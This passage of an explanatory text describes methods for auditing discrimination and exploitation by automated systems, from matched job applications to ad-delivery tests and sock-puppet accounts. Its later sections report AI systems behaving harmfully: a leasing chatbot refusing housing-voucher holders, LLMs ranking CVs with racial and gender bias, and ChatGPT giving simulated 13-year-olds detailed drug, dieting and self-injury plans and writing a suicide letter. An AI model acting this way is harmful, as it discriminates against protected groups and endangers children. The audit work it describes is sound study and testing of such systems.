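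### Judging one employer from a few applications

Few testers can send 1,000 applications to one employer. *Reasonable Doubt* (Kline and Walters, 2020) shows how much an investigator can learn from four or ten applications by combining the employer's replies with a large experiment's findings about employers in general.

Suppose an employer receives two applications with White names and two with Black names, and calls back only the two White applicants. There are six ways to choose two applicants from four, so an employer that ignored names and called back two people would choose this pair one time in six. One such result is weak evidence of discrimination, but in Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, 34% of the employers that called back two people chose the two White applicants, about twice the share expected by chance.

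Some of those employers must have been discriminating. Even if every discriminating employer always chose the White pair, about a fifth of the employers with two callbacks would have to discriminate to bring the total to 34%. By using the patterns in all the callbacks, Kline and Walters raised this minimum to 44%, so at most 56% were not discriminating. An earlier draft, *Audits as Evidence* (Kline and Walters, 2019), then applies Bayes' rule to find the chance that an employer that chose only the White pair was not discriminating:

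(1/6 × 0.56) / 0.34 ≈ 0.27

The chance that it was discriminating is therefore at least 73%. In a later experiment with recent graduates, the same pattern of replies implied a chance of at least 85%. An experiment in Mexico sent each employer four men's and four women's applications. An employer that called back one woman and nobody else had at least a 90% chance of discriminating against men. A few applications can therefore sometimes be enough if the investigator already knows a lot about similar employers.

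These percentages depend heavily on the statistical model. When Kline and Walters fitted a simpler model to the data on recent graduates, the chance that an employer calling only the White pair was discriminating fell to 62%, below the supposed minimum of 85%. It rose to 79% if the two White applicants also had weaker CVs than the two Black ones.

Kline and Walters used the simpler model to estimate how many discriminating employers a regulator could catch. In that model, 17% of employers discriminate against Black applicants. A regulator that investigates only when the chance of discrimination exceeds 80% would catch almost none of them by sending four applications to each employer. With ten applications, it would catch about 7.5% of the discriminating employers and investigate fewer than 0.2% of the others. Among 1,000 employers, that is about 13 of the 170 that discriminate and one or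 two of the other 830. An ordinary significance test at the 1% level, with four applications per employer, would lead to more investigations, but most of them would be mistaken.

The method also assumes that an employer judges each application separately. Kline and Walters tested this and found no sign that the other applications sent to an employer, or the order in which they arrived, affected its replies. They suspect the assumption would fail if testers sent many more applications. It would probably also fail for a landlord who stops replying once somebody has taken the flat.

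A regulator can sensibly use the calculation to decide whom to inspect. In court, an employer could object that much of the evidence against it concerns other employers' behaviour. A claimant can answer that objection by sending the employer more applications. Kline and colleagues thought it unclear whether even a large statistical audit could win a US case by itself, because a gap in replies does not settle every question about intent.

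### Leasing chatbots that refused vouchers

Some testers don't need a matched partner because they are refused explicitly. In the United States, many poorer tenants pay part of their rent with a government housing voucher, and many states and cities forbid landlords from rejecting tenants for using one. Civil Beat (2026) described a complaint about two large housing developments in Hawaii, based on testers' phone calls to leasing agents. One agent told a tester that her voucher wouldn't count towards the income requirement. The group behind the complaint cited only calls in which the violation was beyond dispute.

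Leasing chatbots can make such refusals on a larger scale. Liz Richardson, a voucher holder in Illinois, asked the chatbot on a property company's website about a flat, and it told her the company would not accept her voucher. She complained to Open Communities, a fair-housing group near Chicago, which spent more than six months investigating the chatbot's answers about other properties. In September 2023, Richardson and the group sued the managers, Harbor Group, and the chatbot's supplier, PERQ. According to Open Communities (2024), the chatbot had issued refusals at over 100 properties.

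The federal Fair Housing Act covers race but doesn't list vouchers, so the claim that the chatbot's replies discriminated by race depended on who holds vouchers. Open Communities' *Fair Housing Lawsuit Challenges Discriminatory AI Tools Used by Local Housing Provider* (2023) states that African Americans make up 78% of voucher holders in Illinois and 85% in the Chicago area. These figures show whom the chatbot's rule on vouchers disadvantaged. Together with the tests that established the rule, they can support a claim of disparate impact, which a paired test alone cannot prove.

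The parties settled in January 2024, so the court never ruled on the argument. Harbor Group agreed not to reject applicants solely because of their source of income, and the defendants accepted two years of monitoring by Open Communities.

A chatbot with preprogrammed answers is unusually easy to test because it tends to give everyone the same reply, with almost no random variation. The law firm Spencer Fane warns landlords that testers can question a chatbot repeatedly and keep the transcripts, whereas tests of human agents often depend on someone's memory of a conversation.

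It may be harder to establish who made the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Fair Housing Organizations and Tenant Turner Reach Agreement* (2026) describes how testers and a review of listings found that Tenant Turner's software restricted voucher holders from booking their own viewings. The restriction depended on criteria chosen by each landlord. A tester would have seen the same missing button whether the landlord or the software company was responsible. Tenant Turner removed the feature and paid $85,000 to three fair-housing groups without admitting liability.

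### Insurance quotes that change with birthplace

Online price calculators suit this method especially well because a tester can enter the same customer's details twice, changing only one answer. A single driver can also run the test. AlgorithmWatch's *Costly birthplace* quotes a man with Italian and Nigerian nationality who phoned an insurer twice and got a different price when he changed the nationality he gave.

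In 2021, Fabris and colleagues systematically requested quotes for matched drivers on an Italian car insurance comparison website. In extreme cases, a driver born in Laos was quoted €1,000 more than an otherwise identical driver born in Milan. Birthplace also affected the quotes they collected directly from one insurer's website, so the comparison site was not the only cause.

Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues (2025), in *Testing software for non-discrimination*, repeated the audit with 7,680 queries over two weeks in January 2024. They randomised the order of the queries and submitted some profiles twice to measure how much quotes varied between identical queries. In 98% of those control pairs, the cheapest quotes were within €5 of each other. When the profiles differed only in whether the driver was born in Morocco or Milan, no pair was within €5. The median difference was €125 against the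 Moroccan-born driver, and €252 for the average of the five cheapest quotes. In at least one pair in twenty, however, the Moroccan-born driver's cheapest quote was about €255 lower.

Insurers in the EU may not use sex to set prices, but sex apparently changed some of these insurers' prices. Only 89% of the pairs of men and women had prices within €5 of each other, compared with 98% of the control pairs. Some of the differences favoured women and others favoured men. The median difference was zero and a test of the median was not significant (p = 0.72), so an auditor who looked only at the median would have missed the effect.

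These results are strong evidence that the system used birthplace, since nothing else about the driver changed. It is less certain that the pricing was illegal. EU law forbids insurers to charge more because of nationality, but people born in Morocco may be Italian citizens, so a claimant would have to connect birthplace to a characteristic that the law protects.

### Language models that screen CVs

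Researchers have adapted the matched application to test language models, which can read and rank CVs. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used real job postings and created four pairs of fictitious candidates for each, with names from Bertrand and Mullainathan and from Kline and colleagues. Its comparison between men and women covered 48,048 pairs. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) changed only the name on each CV, using 320 first names from eight groups defined by race and sex.

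Findings in this field are inconsistent. Young and Matthews summarise one earlier study in which models gave the least favourable advice about Black women, and another in which hiring and salary recommendations favoured names that suggested White women. In a third, models favoured White over Hispanic applicants, but the result depended on the wording of the prompt. A bias found with one prompt may therefore not appear with the prompt an employer uses.

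*Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tested four models on 210 CVs and 14 job descriptions, and found that swapping the order of two CVs significantly changed which one a model chose. A tester should therefore submit every pair in both orders. This is easy when testing a program, but a human recruiter would remember the first attempt.

A model can also look fair because it can't judge applicants. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) describes two experiments on eight AI platforms. The first compared matched CVs and found racial and gender bias that varied with the role and the platform. The second used CVs that didn't fit the job, and several platforms that had seemed relatively unbiased failed to distinguish relevant experience from irrelevant. A program that chose applicants at random would also pass a matched test, so an audit should include some pairs in which one applicant is plainly better,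 to check that the system rates that applicant higher.

In most of these experiments, researchers give their own instructions to a bare model, but a deployed hiring product contains much more. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes commercial tools in which separate components extract information from CVs, match people to jobs, predict personality and analyse video interviews. Employers may add their own criteria and cut-off scores, and a recruiter may overrule the result.

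The rest of the product can remove a bias in the model or introduce a new one. If an employer deletes names before the model sees the CVs, a test that changes only names will find no difference, but the system might still be unfair. Young and Matthews cite research in which nine models could still detect applicants' demographic identity from the prose of anonymised CVs. A test that finds bias in a bare model is a good reason to question an employer that uses it, but it doesn't prove that the employer treated anyone unequally.

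An outsider can get closer to a real product by testing the software that employers buy. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) adapts the matched-application method to test the software's matching algorithm instead of an employer. If testers can obtain a customer account, they can upload matched CVs and compare the scores. But they will see only how the software behaves under their own settings, which may differ from those of the employer they suspect.

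Applying for real jobs tests the whole hiring process, including the people, but doesn't show which part caused a gap. Kline and colleagues compared companies whose hiring websites used different suppliers' software and found that racial gaps varied little between suppliers. They concluded that screening algorithms were unlikely to explain the differences between companies. But they sent their applications before language models became common in hiring, and their comparison would miss a bias that all the suppliers shared.

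Separating the software's effect from the recruiter's usually takes the company's help, because an outsider can randomise the names on applications but can't control whether software or a recruiter judges them. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes a study that randomly assigned applicants to an AI or a human interviewer and found that the AI interviews led to 12% more job offers. The study did not measure discrimination, but the same design could be used to do so.

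### The Heckman-Siegelman objection

In 1993, the economist James Heckman and Peter Siegelman, who also worked on the car-dealership study, argued that matched tests can show a gap where there is no prejudice, or hide prejudice that exists. Matching equalises only the traits the employer can see, so the employer may still make different assumptions about applicants' other traits, and may be more uncertain about those traits in one group than in another.

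Suppose an employer invites everyone whose quality seems to exceed a certain bar. The written qualifications put an applicant one point below the bar if the CV is weak and one point above it if the CV is strong. The employer's guess about everything else follows a bell curve with an average of zero for both groups, but the standard deviation is 1 for group A and 1.5 for group B. The invitation rates are then as follows:

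| Applications | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Weak CVs | 15.9% | 25.2% |
| Strong CVs | 84.1% | 74.8% |
| Weak CVs, with a half-point penalty for group B | 15.9% | 15.9% |

In the first two rows, the employer has the same average opinion of both groups, yet the test shows a gap whose direction depends on how good the CVs are. In the third row, the employer marks down everyone in group B, but the test shows no gap.

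David Neumark's solution, in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (2012), is to send both weak and strong applications and compare how much the extra qualifications help each group. On a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, group A's two rates correspond to positions of −1 and +1, 2 points apart. Group B's rates in the first two rows correspond to about −0.67 and +0.67, only 1.33 points apart. The ratio, 2 / 1.33, recovers group B's standard deviation of 1.5. Both groups' positions are centred on zero, so there is no penalty. A half-point penalty would have shifted group B's centre.

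Neumark's correction works only if the employer gives both groups the same credit for the same qualification. Neumark applied it to Bertrand and Mullainathan's data and still found discrimination against Black applicants. But when Neumark and Judith Rich later reanalysed a larger set of experiments, about half of the estimates for jobs fell to near zero or lost statistical significance, while the estimates for housing held up.

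The objection weakens claims about prejudice more than it weakens legal claims of unequal treatment. Kline and colleagues point out that US law forbids employers to treat people differently because of race, whether out of dislike or because of a belief about the group. An employer that invites fewer Black applicants because it is less certain about them has still treated them differently because of race. The third row is the greater worry for testers, because in that case they would clear an employer that discriminates. Testers of software can easily guard against this by submitting CVs of every quality, from very poor to excellent.

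### Whether a name signals race or class

An employer, like the letting agents in the earlier example, may take a name as a sign of class. Kline and colleagues tested this with 19 first names for each combination of race and sex. Names within each group suggest different family backgrounds, so employers should have treated them differently if class mattered much. The team found no significant differences within groups, which supports the view that the names mainly conveyed race and sex, though the study could have missed a modest effect of class.

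Kline and Walters add that American courts would probably reject the distinction anyway. If an employer uses names to guess at applicants' backgrounds, a court is likely to see this as a pretext for racial discrimination.

The choice of signal matters more with language models. Young and Matthews describe a study by Tonneau and colleagues, who used 14.8 million prompts to compare different ways of signalling the same group. The signals changed the models' answers in ways that only partly overlapped, and both the size and the direction of the apparent bias depended on the signal. An audit that uses only names measures how a model reacts to names, so a tester who wants to make a broader claim about race should repeat the test with another signal, such as membership of a cultural association.

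### Decisions that need a real history

Matched testing works best when a system will respond to an invented person. Kline and colleagues had to drop some companies partway through because new technical barriers on their websites blocked applications. When the insurance comparison site blocked automated queries, Rondina and colleagues had to enter some profiles by hand and test fewer of them. These obstacles make an audit slower and smaller, but a system that checks each applicant's identity against official records can stop it altogether.

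In lending, a matched test may have to end before the lending decision. Justice Department testers pose as borrowers and ask about loans, which can reveal that a bank quotes different terms or discourages some customers. But the decision to lend usually depends on a credit history held under a real person's name. An invented applicant has none, and two real applicants will not have identical ones. Turner and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in housing, where their tests could not measure what happens once people apply for a home, seek a mortgage or negotiate a lease.

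Refusals of health cover are harder still to test. An insurer's program may use years of diagnoses, past claims and doctors' notes, which a tester can't fabricate without involving a clinic. Researchers can give invented patients to a bare language model, as Young and Matthews did, but the answers reveal little about how a particular insurer has set up its system. A patient whose insurer refuses to pay for a scan has a refusal letter and a medical file, but no counterpart with the same file and a different race. To find out whether race affected the decision, investigators would need the records of many patients and have to adjust for medical differences that a matched test would eliminate.

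## Buying advertisements to see who is shown them

Online advertising also relies on people's real histories, but an auditor can test it without posing as a user. Anyone can open an advertiser's account, buy an ad for a real job or flat, aim it at equal numbers of men and women, and check the platform's reports to see who saw it. Unlike AdFisher, which recorded the ads its browsers received, this method tracks who receives a particular ad.

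The advertiser chooses a target audience, and the platform then decides who in that audience sees the ad, a stage called delivery. Early investigations examined targeting. In 2016, reporters at ProPublica bought housing ads on Facebook that excluded users with certain "ethnic affinities". Facebook later agreed to stop advertisers of housing, jobs and credit from targeting by age, sex or postcode. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) were the first to demonstrate that delivery can favour one group even when the targeting is neutral.

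### Using location to reveal race

Facebook tells advertisers the sex, age and location of the people who saw an ad, but not their race. Ali and colleagues made location stand in for race:

1. They took names, addresses and self-reported race from North Carolina's public voter records.
2. They divided the state's main media markets, the regions in Facebook's reports, into two sets. They picked 400,000 White voters from the set around Raleigh and Wilmington, and 400,000 Black voters from the set that included Charlotte and Greensboro.
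3. They uploaded this list to Facebook, which matched the voters to user accounts. A viewer in Raleigh was then almost certainly White, and a viewer in Charlotte Black.
4. They built a second audience with the races swapped between the regions, so that they could tell a racial difference from a local one.
5. They ran the ads they wanted to compare at the same time, with the same audience, budget and bidding strategy, and collected Facebook's figures every two minutes.

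An auditor needs at least two ads because one ad's audience proves little. If 60% of its viewers are Black, the reason may be that more of the Black voters on the list have Facebook accounts or were online that day. If a second ad, running alongside the first, has an audience that is 45% Black, those explanations can't account for the difference because they apply equally to both ads.

The team used this method to advertise 11 kinds of job, with links to real vacancies. At the extremes, the audience was 90% male and 72% White for lumber job ads, 85% female for supermarket cashier ads, and 75% Black for taxi driver ads. The audience for housing ads was between 51% and 72% Black, depending on the property. The study cost a little over $8,500.

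The evidence on sex is stronger than the evidence on race. Facebook reports sex directly, but the team ran the job ads on only one arrangement of regions, so part of the racial gap between two jobs could come from differences between cities. They ran each housing ad on both the original and the swapped audience, which rules this out for housing. They cautioned that their results describe their own ads, and that another employer's ad for lumberjacks might reach different people.

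### Similar jobs at companies with different workforces

US law lets employers prefer people who have the qualifications a job requires, so Facebook could defend showing lumberjack ads mostly to men by arguing that more men than women are qualified. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, designed a test to exclude this defence. They paired ads for similar jobs at two companies, one of which employed a much larger share of women. For example, 98% of Domino's delivery drivers were men, while more than half of the drivers for Instacart, a grocery delivery service, were women. Someone qualified for one job is qualified for the other, so a platform that considered only qualifications should show both ads to the same mix of men and women.

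They ran each pair of ads on Facebook and LinkedIn in February 2021, using three different audiences and neutral pictures and wording. LinkedIn doesn't report viewers' sex, so they used county as a proxy. The table shows how many of the three runs produced a statistically significant difference. For the first two columns of results, they asked the platform to find people likely to respond to the ad. For the last, they asked Facebook to show it to as many people as possible.

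| Job | Company or sector with more men | Company or sector with more women | Facebook, likely to respond | LinkedIn, likely to respond | Facebook, as many people as possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's | Instacart | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Software engineer | Nvidia | Netflix | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive | Reeds Jewelers | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

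On Facebook, the company or sector with more women also had more women in its ad's audience. The last column helps show whether the employer or Facebook is responsible. If the skew appeared only when the employer asked for likely applicants, Facebook could blame the employer. The gaps shrank when the team asked for the widest audience, but most of them remained, which suggests that the platform is responsible.

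The LinkedIn result is weaker evidence of fairness than the row of zeros suggests. In one run, LinkedIn showed the Instacart ad 232 times to women and 194 times to men, so women received 54.5% of the showings. For the Domino's ad the figures were 233 and 241, or 49.2%. The test compares the two shares, *p*₁ and *p*₂, using the combined share *p* and the number of showings of each ad, *n*₁ and *n*₂:

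z = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)] = 0.053 / 0.033 ≈ 1.6

The threshold for significance is 1.96, so this difference is not significant. But the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −1 to +12 percentage points, so this run alone can't rule out a substantial skew. LinkedIn also hides a county when two or fewer people there saw the ad, which left the sex of 31% to 44% of the viewers unknown. The one significant result on LinkedIn only just passed the threshold, and nine tests of a fair system would produce at least one false alarm about 37% of the time.

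The design also depends on the two jobs being alike. This is easy to accept for delivery drivers but more debatable for sales associates, since someone who has sold cars may know nothing about jewellery.

### Advertisements for colleges

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) adapted the design to race in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*. In the United States, 25% of students at for-profit colleges are Black, compared with 14% at public colleges. The team paired three for-profit colleges with three public ones, all of which offered online degrees and admitted about half or more of their applicants. One pair was Strayer University, where 79% of students are Black, and Colorado State University, where 7% are.

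The first ads had nearly identical wording and showed only a campus or a logo. In all six runs, Facebook's owner, Meta, delivered the for-profit college's ad to a larger share of Black users, and the difference was significant in five. The team then used pictures from the colleges' own ads in Meta's public advertisement archive. The for-profit colleges' ads mostly pictured Black students, while the public colleges' ads mostly pictured White students. With these pictures, the gap in one comparison involving Strayer grew from 7 to 11 percentage points.

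In a third experiment, the team advertised DeVry, Grand Canyon and Keiser, universities whose marketing or recruitment had attracted legal scrutiny. All three ads reached a larger share of Black users than the public universities' ads did, and the difference was significant in two of the three pairs. While people lose out by not seeing a job ad, they may be harmed by seeing these ads, since studies have linked for-profit colleges to lower earnings and more loan defaults.

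### The platform's model, rival bids and users' clicks

When a user opens Facebook, ads compete in an auction to appear. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the Meta model's prediction of how likely the user is to click or do whatever else the advertiser wants. A skewed audience may therefore result from the model's predictions, from rival advertisers who bid more for some users, or from the past clicks used to train the model.

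Competing advertisers' bids alone can change who sees an ad. Ali and colleagues ran the same ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was over 55% male at the lowest budgets and under 45% male at the highest. The likely reason is that advertisers compete harder for women, so an ad with a small budget loses those auctions.

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann argue in both papers that simultaneous ads face the same rivals, so any difference between their audiences must come from the platform's algorithm. This argument is mostly convincing but has a gap. Suppose two ads each bid $2 per click and have no quality score. The platform's model predicts that 5% of viewers will click on the first ad and 6% on the second, for men and women alike. The ads are then worth 10 and 12 cents per showing. If the best rival ad is worth 9 cents for a man and 11 cents for a woman, the first ad wins only the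 men and the second wins both. The second ad therefore reaches women and the first does not, even though the model predicted no difference between the sexes for either ad.

This effect is probably too small to explain the results for lumberjacks and cashiers, since a fiftyfold change in budget moved the male share by only about ten points. It is a more plausible explanation for the college ads, where one of the gaps was 7 points. If the for-profit colleges' ads were less attractive to everyone, they might have won auctions mainly for the users on whom rivals bid least. Meta runs the auction, so this explanation might not excuse the company, but the remedy would differ from the one for a biased model.

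The same difficulty arises outside experiments. *Into the Unknown* (2026) examined a real campaign on Google's advertising platform for resources for small-business owners, and found that some ads went disproportionately to users whom Google had labelled male. It describes competition between advertisers as one known cause of skew. Google also infers the labels, so an auditor who relies on them inherits any mistakes.

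Users' clicks are the hardest factor to isolate. Ali and colleagues ruled out the possibility that viewers' reactions to a picture during the campaign had created the skew. They made pictures with stereotypically male or female themes 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but software could still read the image. When they targeted adults across the United States, the audience was about 60% male for the "male" squares and about 45% male for the "female" ones, much like the audiences for the visible versions. Viewers couldn't see what was in the pictures, so software must have sorted them. But the software may have learned its associations from years of earlier clicks or from advertisers who had aimed similar ads at men, and an outsider who sees only the final audience cannot tell which.

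### The US settlement and a test of its remedy

The published audits supported legal action against Meta, according to Imana and colleagues' study of college ads. In 2022, Meta settled US Department of Justice allegations of discrimination in the delivery of housing ads and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System, which adjusts an ad's audience to reduce skew, whatever its cause.

The system compares each group's share of an ad's showings with its share of all the ads Meta showed to the target audience in the previous 30 days. Suppose men and women normally receive half each, but this ad has gone 40% to men and 60% to women. The variance is half the sum of the two differences, (0.1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.1, so a tenth of the showings would have to move from women to men. The system then raises or lowers the ad's bids to close the gap. Among housing ads with at least 1,000 showings, 91.7% must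 have a variance by sex below 10%, and 81% must have a variance by race below 10%. Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

Meta pays the settlement's official reviewer, who checks Meta's calculations using data Meta supplies and doesn't buy test ads. Imana, Shen and colleagues therefore ran their own test, buying pairs of identical ads for products such as golf and hair care and labelling one ad in each pair as a housing ad to switch the system on. The variance by race exceeded 10% in all 18 comparisons without the label and fell below 10% in all 18 with it. The team couldn't see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the average audience of the labelled ads. This makes the system look somewhat more effective, because it compares those ads with their own average, but the contrast with the unlabelled ads is still good evidence that the system works for housing.

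Meta has voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where it seems to do much less. The team ran the hair-care ad under each label, targeting the same three audiences. Black users made up 43% to 44% of those shown the ad when the label was housing, 55% to 60% when it was jobs or credit, and 60% to 65% when there was no label. The team tested only one ad, but under the jobs and credit labels the system missed the 10% threshold set for housing ads every time.

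Under the remedy, labelled ads also reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and each person cost 12% more to reach. Because the settlement measures balance by showings instead of people, an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced.

### The Dutch and French decisions

Both European decisions followed complaints based on tests by Global Witness, a campaign group based in England. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann, described the method in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (October 2026). Global Witness paid Facebook to advertise real vacancies from the job site Indeed, with neutral pictures and wording, and checked who had seen them after about a week. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in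 its advertising model*, men made up 90.9% of the audience for jobs such as mechanic, and women made up 78.6% for jobs such as preschool teacher.

On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by sex in showing job ads to Dutch users. The complainants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, summarised the reasoning in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*. Global Witness's research created a presumption of discrimination, which Meta then had to rebut and did not. The Institute added that Meta must monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract any stereotyping it finds.

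Global Witness had not paired similar jobs, so its figures could partly reflect who was qualified to be a mechanic. The Institute did not need that stricter design, because the test only had to make discrimination plausible enough to require an explanation from Meta. An advertising audit is therefore much more useful to claimants than if they had to rule out every other cause.

Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. In a statement quoted by MediaLaws, it also said that it doesn't allow advertisers to target job ads by gender. This addresses targeting, but Global Witness had tested delivery. Bannor told Anadolu Ajansı that Meta acknowledged at the hearing that its algorithm uses gender, along with age, interests and location. Global Witness could not have established this from the audience figures, because a model that never receives a user's sex can still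 largely infer it from their interests.

France's equality body, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025, after Global Witness had found comparable results in France. HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory* quotes the French body's finding that the system treats users "differently because of their gender" and constitutes indirect discrimination. The quoted phrase sounds more like direct discrimination, which shows how poorly the two categories fit a model that learns from behaviour. The French body recommended that Meta make its job ads non-discriminatory and gave it three months to report on its measures, according to the Reuters story carried by LexisNexis. Meta replied that it disagreed and was "assessing our options", which Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) treated as a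 rejection of the ruling.

Global Witness also found that some ads favoured certain age groups, but the Dutch Institute did not find age discrimination. Bannor suspects that race and migrant background also affect ad delivery, though the test could show differences only by sex and age. Facebook doesn't report race, and European electoral rolls don't normally record it, so European testers can't copy the method used in North Carolina as it stands.

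## Fake accounts that imitate vulnerable users

An advertiser's reports show which groups saw an ad, but not how a platform treats a particular user over time. If investigators suspect that a system exploits people who are very young, disabled or in debt, they need to see what those people see. In a sock-puppet audit, researchers run fake accounts that imitate chosen kinds of user and record what the system sends them. AdFisher used simple sock puppets, which were browsers posing as men, women or people worried about addiction.

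In a sock-puppet audit, as with matched applications, the researcher chooses which trait differs between two accounts. A letting agent sees the name on an application immediately, but a recommendation system may need days of clicks to infer a user's traits. Much of the effort therefore goes into generating those clicks and checking that the system has inferred the intended trait.

### Building and checking a persona

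A typical audit has six steps:

1. Choose a persona. The researchers list the traits that the account should signal, such as age, sex, location and interests, and decide which one will vary.
2. Create clean accounts. Each gets a browser with no history and its own internet connection, so that the platform can't easily link the accounts to each other.
3. Train the system. The account visits websites, watches videos or sends messages typical of the persona.
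4. Check that the training has worked.
5. Run control accounts at the same time. An untrained account shows what any new user gets, and identical copies of each persona show the noise floor.
6. Log every output, with the time, the page and the persona that received it.

Asplund, Eslami and colleagues (2020), in *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets*, used this method to test housing websites. They trained browser profiles to look like users of a particular race, sex or both. They counted the housing ads each profile received and compared the order in which major property sites listed homes for different profiles. The number and type of ads varied with the profile's race, and the recommended properties varied with its sex. The accompanying dataset covers 7 December 2018 to 19 March 2019. It records the time, the page and the profile's training for each ad, so other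 researchers can repeat the comparison.

The websites in this audit responded to browsing histories that people of one race are more likely to have, without receiving anyone's race directly, which is why Asplund and colleagues described their subject as indirect discrimination. A claimant would still have to show that real people of that race were at a disadvantage, and the website's operator could try to justify the rule.

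Researchers usually build such a history from websites that one group visits unusually often. *Stop Tracking Me Bro! Differential Tracking Of User Demographics On Hyper-partisan Websites* (2020) treated a persona as established once a browser had visited the group's ten most popular websites and stored their cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise a returning browser. It combined two groups' lists to create more specific personas, such as an older woman. *Before & After* (2024) used 100 to 200 websites for each persona, and at least 55% of each site's visitors had to be of the chosen sex. On a video platform, the history consists of videos. The fake users in *Auditing health-related recommendations in social media* (2024), a study of abortion misinformation on YouTube, watched videos in several sessions over a week.

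A visit to a website with a 55% female audience is weak evidence that the visitor is a woman, but visits to several such websites are stronger evidence. If men and women are equally common online, one visit makes the odds 55 to 45 that the visitor is a woman. Ten independent visits raise the odds to (55/45)¹⁰, or about 7.4 to 1, which is a probability of 88%. Real websites overlap in their appeal, so ten visits reveal less than this calculation suggests, and a longer list of websites is safer.

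The fourth step matters most when an audit finds nothing, because a system that never detected the persona will treat it like any other user. *Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections* (2022) ran 150 synthetic users. It used security-testing tools to confirm that each browser had a unique fingerprint, the combination of device and software settings by which websites can recognise a visitor, and a geolocation service to confirm that each connection appeared to come from the right place. These checks showed that websites could track each user, but not what the websites had inferred about that user.

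Some platforms show users what they have inferred about them. *The accuracy of the demographic inferences shown on Google's Ad Settings* (2018) compared Google's guesses about 501 people's age and sex with their own answers. Google often showed no guess, but the guesses it did show were usually right. If the settings page gives the persona's intended sex, the training has probably worked. A blank page does not mean the training failed, since the page was also blank for the AdFisher browsers whose visits to addiction websites had changed the ads they received. A tester can instead look for a change in the outputs, such as more ads for school supplies after an account starts to behave like a child. The check is circular if it uses the same outputs that are under investigation.

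### Changing only the sign of vulnerability

To test for the exploitation that Article 5(1)(b) bans, a researcher gives two accounts the same history and behaviour, adds a sign of youth, disability or economic hardship to one, and compares the outputs. *Why am I seeing this* (2024) describes a tool that automates this for online advertising. The tool creates versions of a persona that differ in one attribute, such as income. It then replaces the user's own Google account, location and browsing history with each version's and collects the ads that version receives.

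A fake account needs much less training on a chatbot because the tester can state the persona's age. Suppose a tester holds 400 conversations with the companion app from the earlier example as a 12-year-old and 400 as a 35-year-old, with otherwise identical scripts. The app uses loneliness to sell an upgrade in 188 of the child's conversations (47%) and 148 of the adult's (37%). The gap is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 17. This would be strong evidence that stating the younger age made the app use loneliness to sell the upgrade more often.

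Two further checks could strengthen the test. One is to add a persona that mentions an irrelevant fact, such as being left-handed, to see whether the app becomes more intimate after any personal remark. The other is to vary the persona's age in steps, say 35, 17, 14 and 12. If the pressure rises at each step, chance or an odd choice of words becomes a less likely explanation.

Distress needs more care because Article 5(1)(b) doesn't list it as a vulnerability in its own right. If a tester writes from the fake account that they have been diagnosed with severe depression, that signals a possible disability, but writing that they have had a bad week may not. Debt fits more easily because the article lists a person's economic situation. A tester who plans to complain to a regulator should therefore choose a clear sign of a listed vulnerability.

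If the company has built safeguards for children, the app may put less pressure on the 12-year-old than on the adult. That would be evidence against exploitation, although any remaining pressure could still harm a child.

### Simulated teenagers on TikTok and ChatGPT

In an early test of this kind, in 2022, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, studied TikTok's video recommendations by opening accounts for imaginary 13-year-olds in four countries. The group used each account to pause on and like videos about body image and mental health. Compared with the other accounts, those with "lose weight" in the username received about three times as many videos that the group classed as harmful, and 12 times as many about suicide and self-harm.

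The username is a sign of vulnerability that TikTok could have used, so the design suits Article 5(1)(b) well. The evidence is weaker than it appears from the ratios, because the group used only a few accounts. After an account likes one video about dieting, TikTok may show it many more, so a small early difference between accounts can grow. The number of independent observations is therefore closer to the number of accounts than to the number of videos. The group also counted videos about self-harm without separating those meant to help from those that encouraged self-harm.

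For *Fake friend* (2025), researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate opened ChatGPT accounts posing as three 13-year-olds interested in self-harm, eating disorders or drugs. They followed a list of 20 prompts for each and recorded the screen. OpenAI required users to be at least 13 and to have a parent's consent if they were under 18, but did not verify either. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025) reported that the chatbot usually warned against risky behaviour, but then gave detailed, personalised plans for drug use, extreme diets or self-injury. The chatbot also wrote a suicide letter to a child's parents.

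The researchers then repeated their prompts on a larger scale. According to Education Week (2025), 638 of the 1,200 responses, or 53%, were harmful, and 47% of those included a follow-up that encouraged further harmful behaviour. The responses came from three lists of 20 prompts, so each prompt received about 20 responses. If responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,200 responses are about as informative as 114 independent ones. The 53% also depends on which prompts the group chose, so it isn't an estimate of how often ChatGPT gave real teenagers harmful advice.

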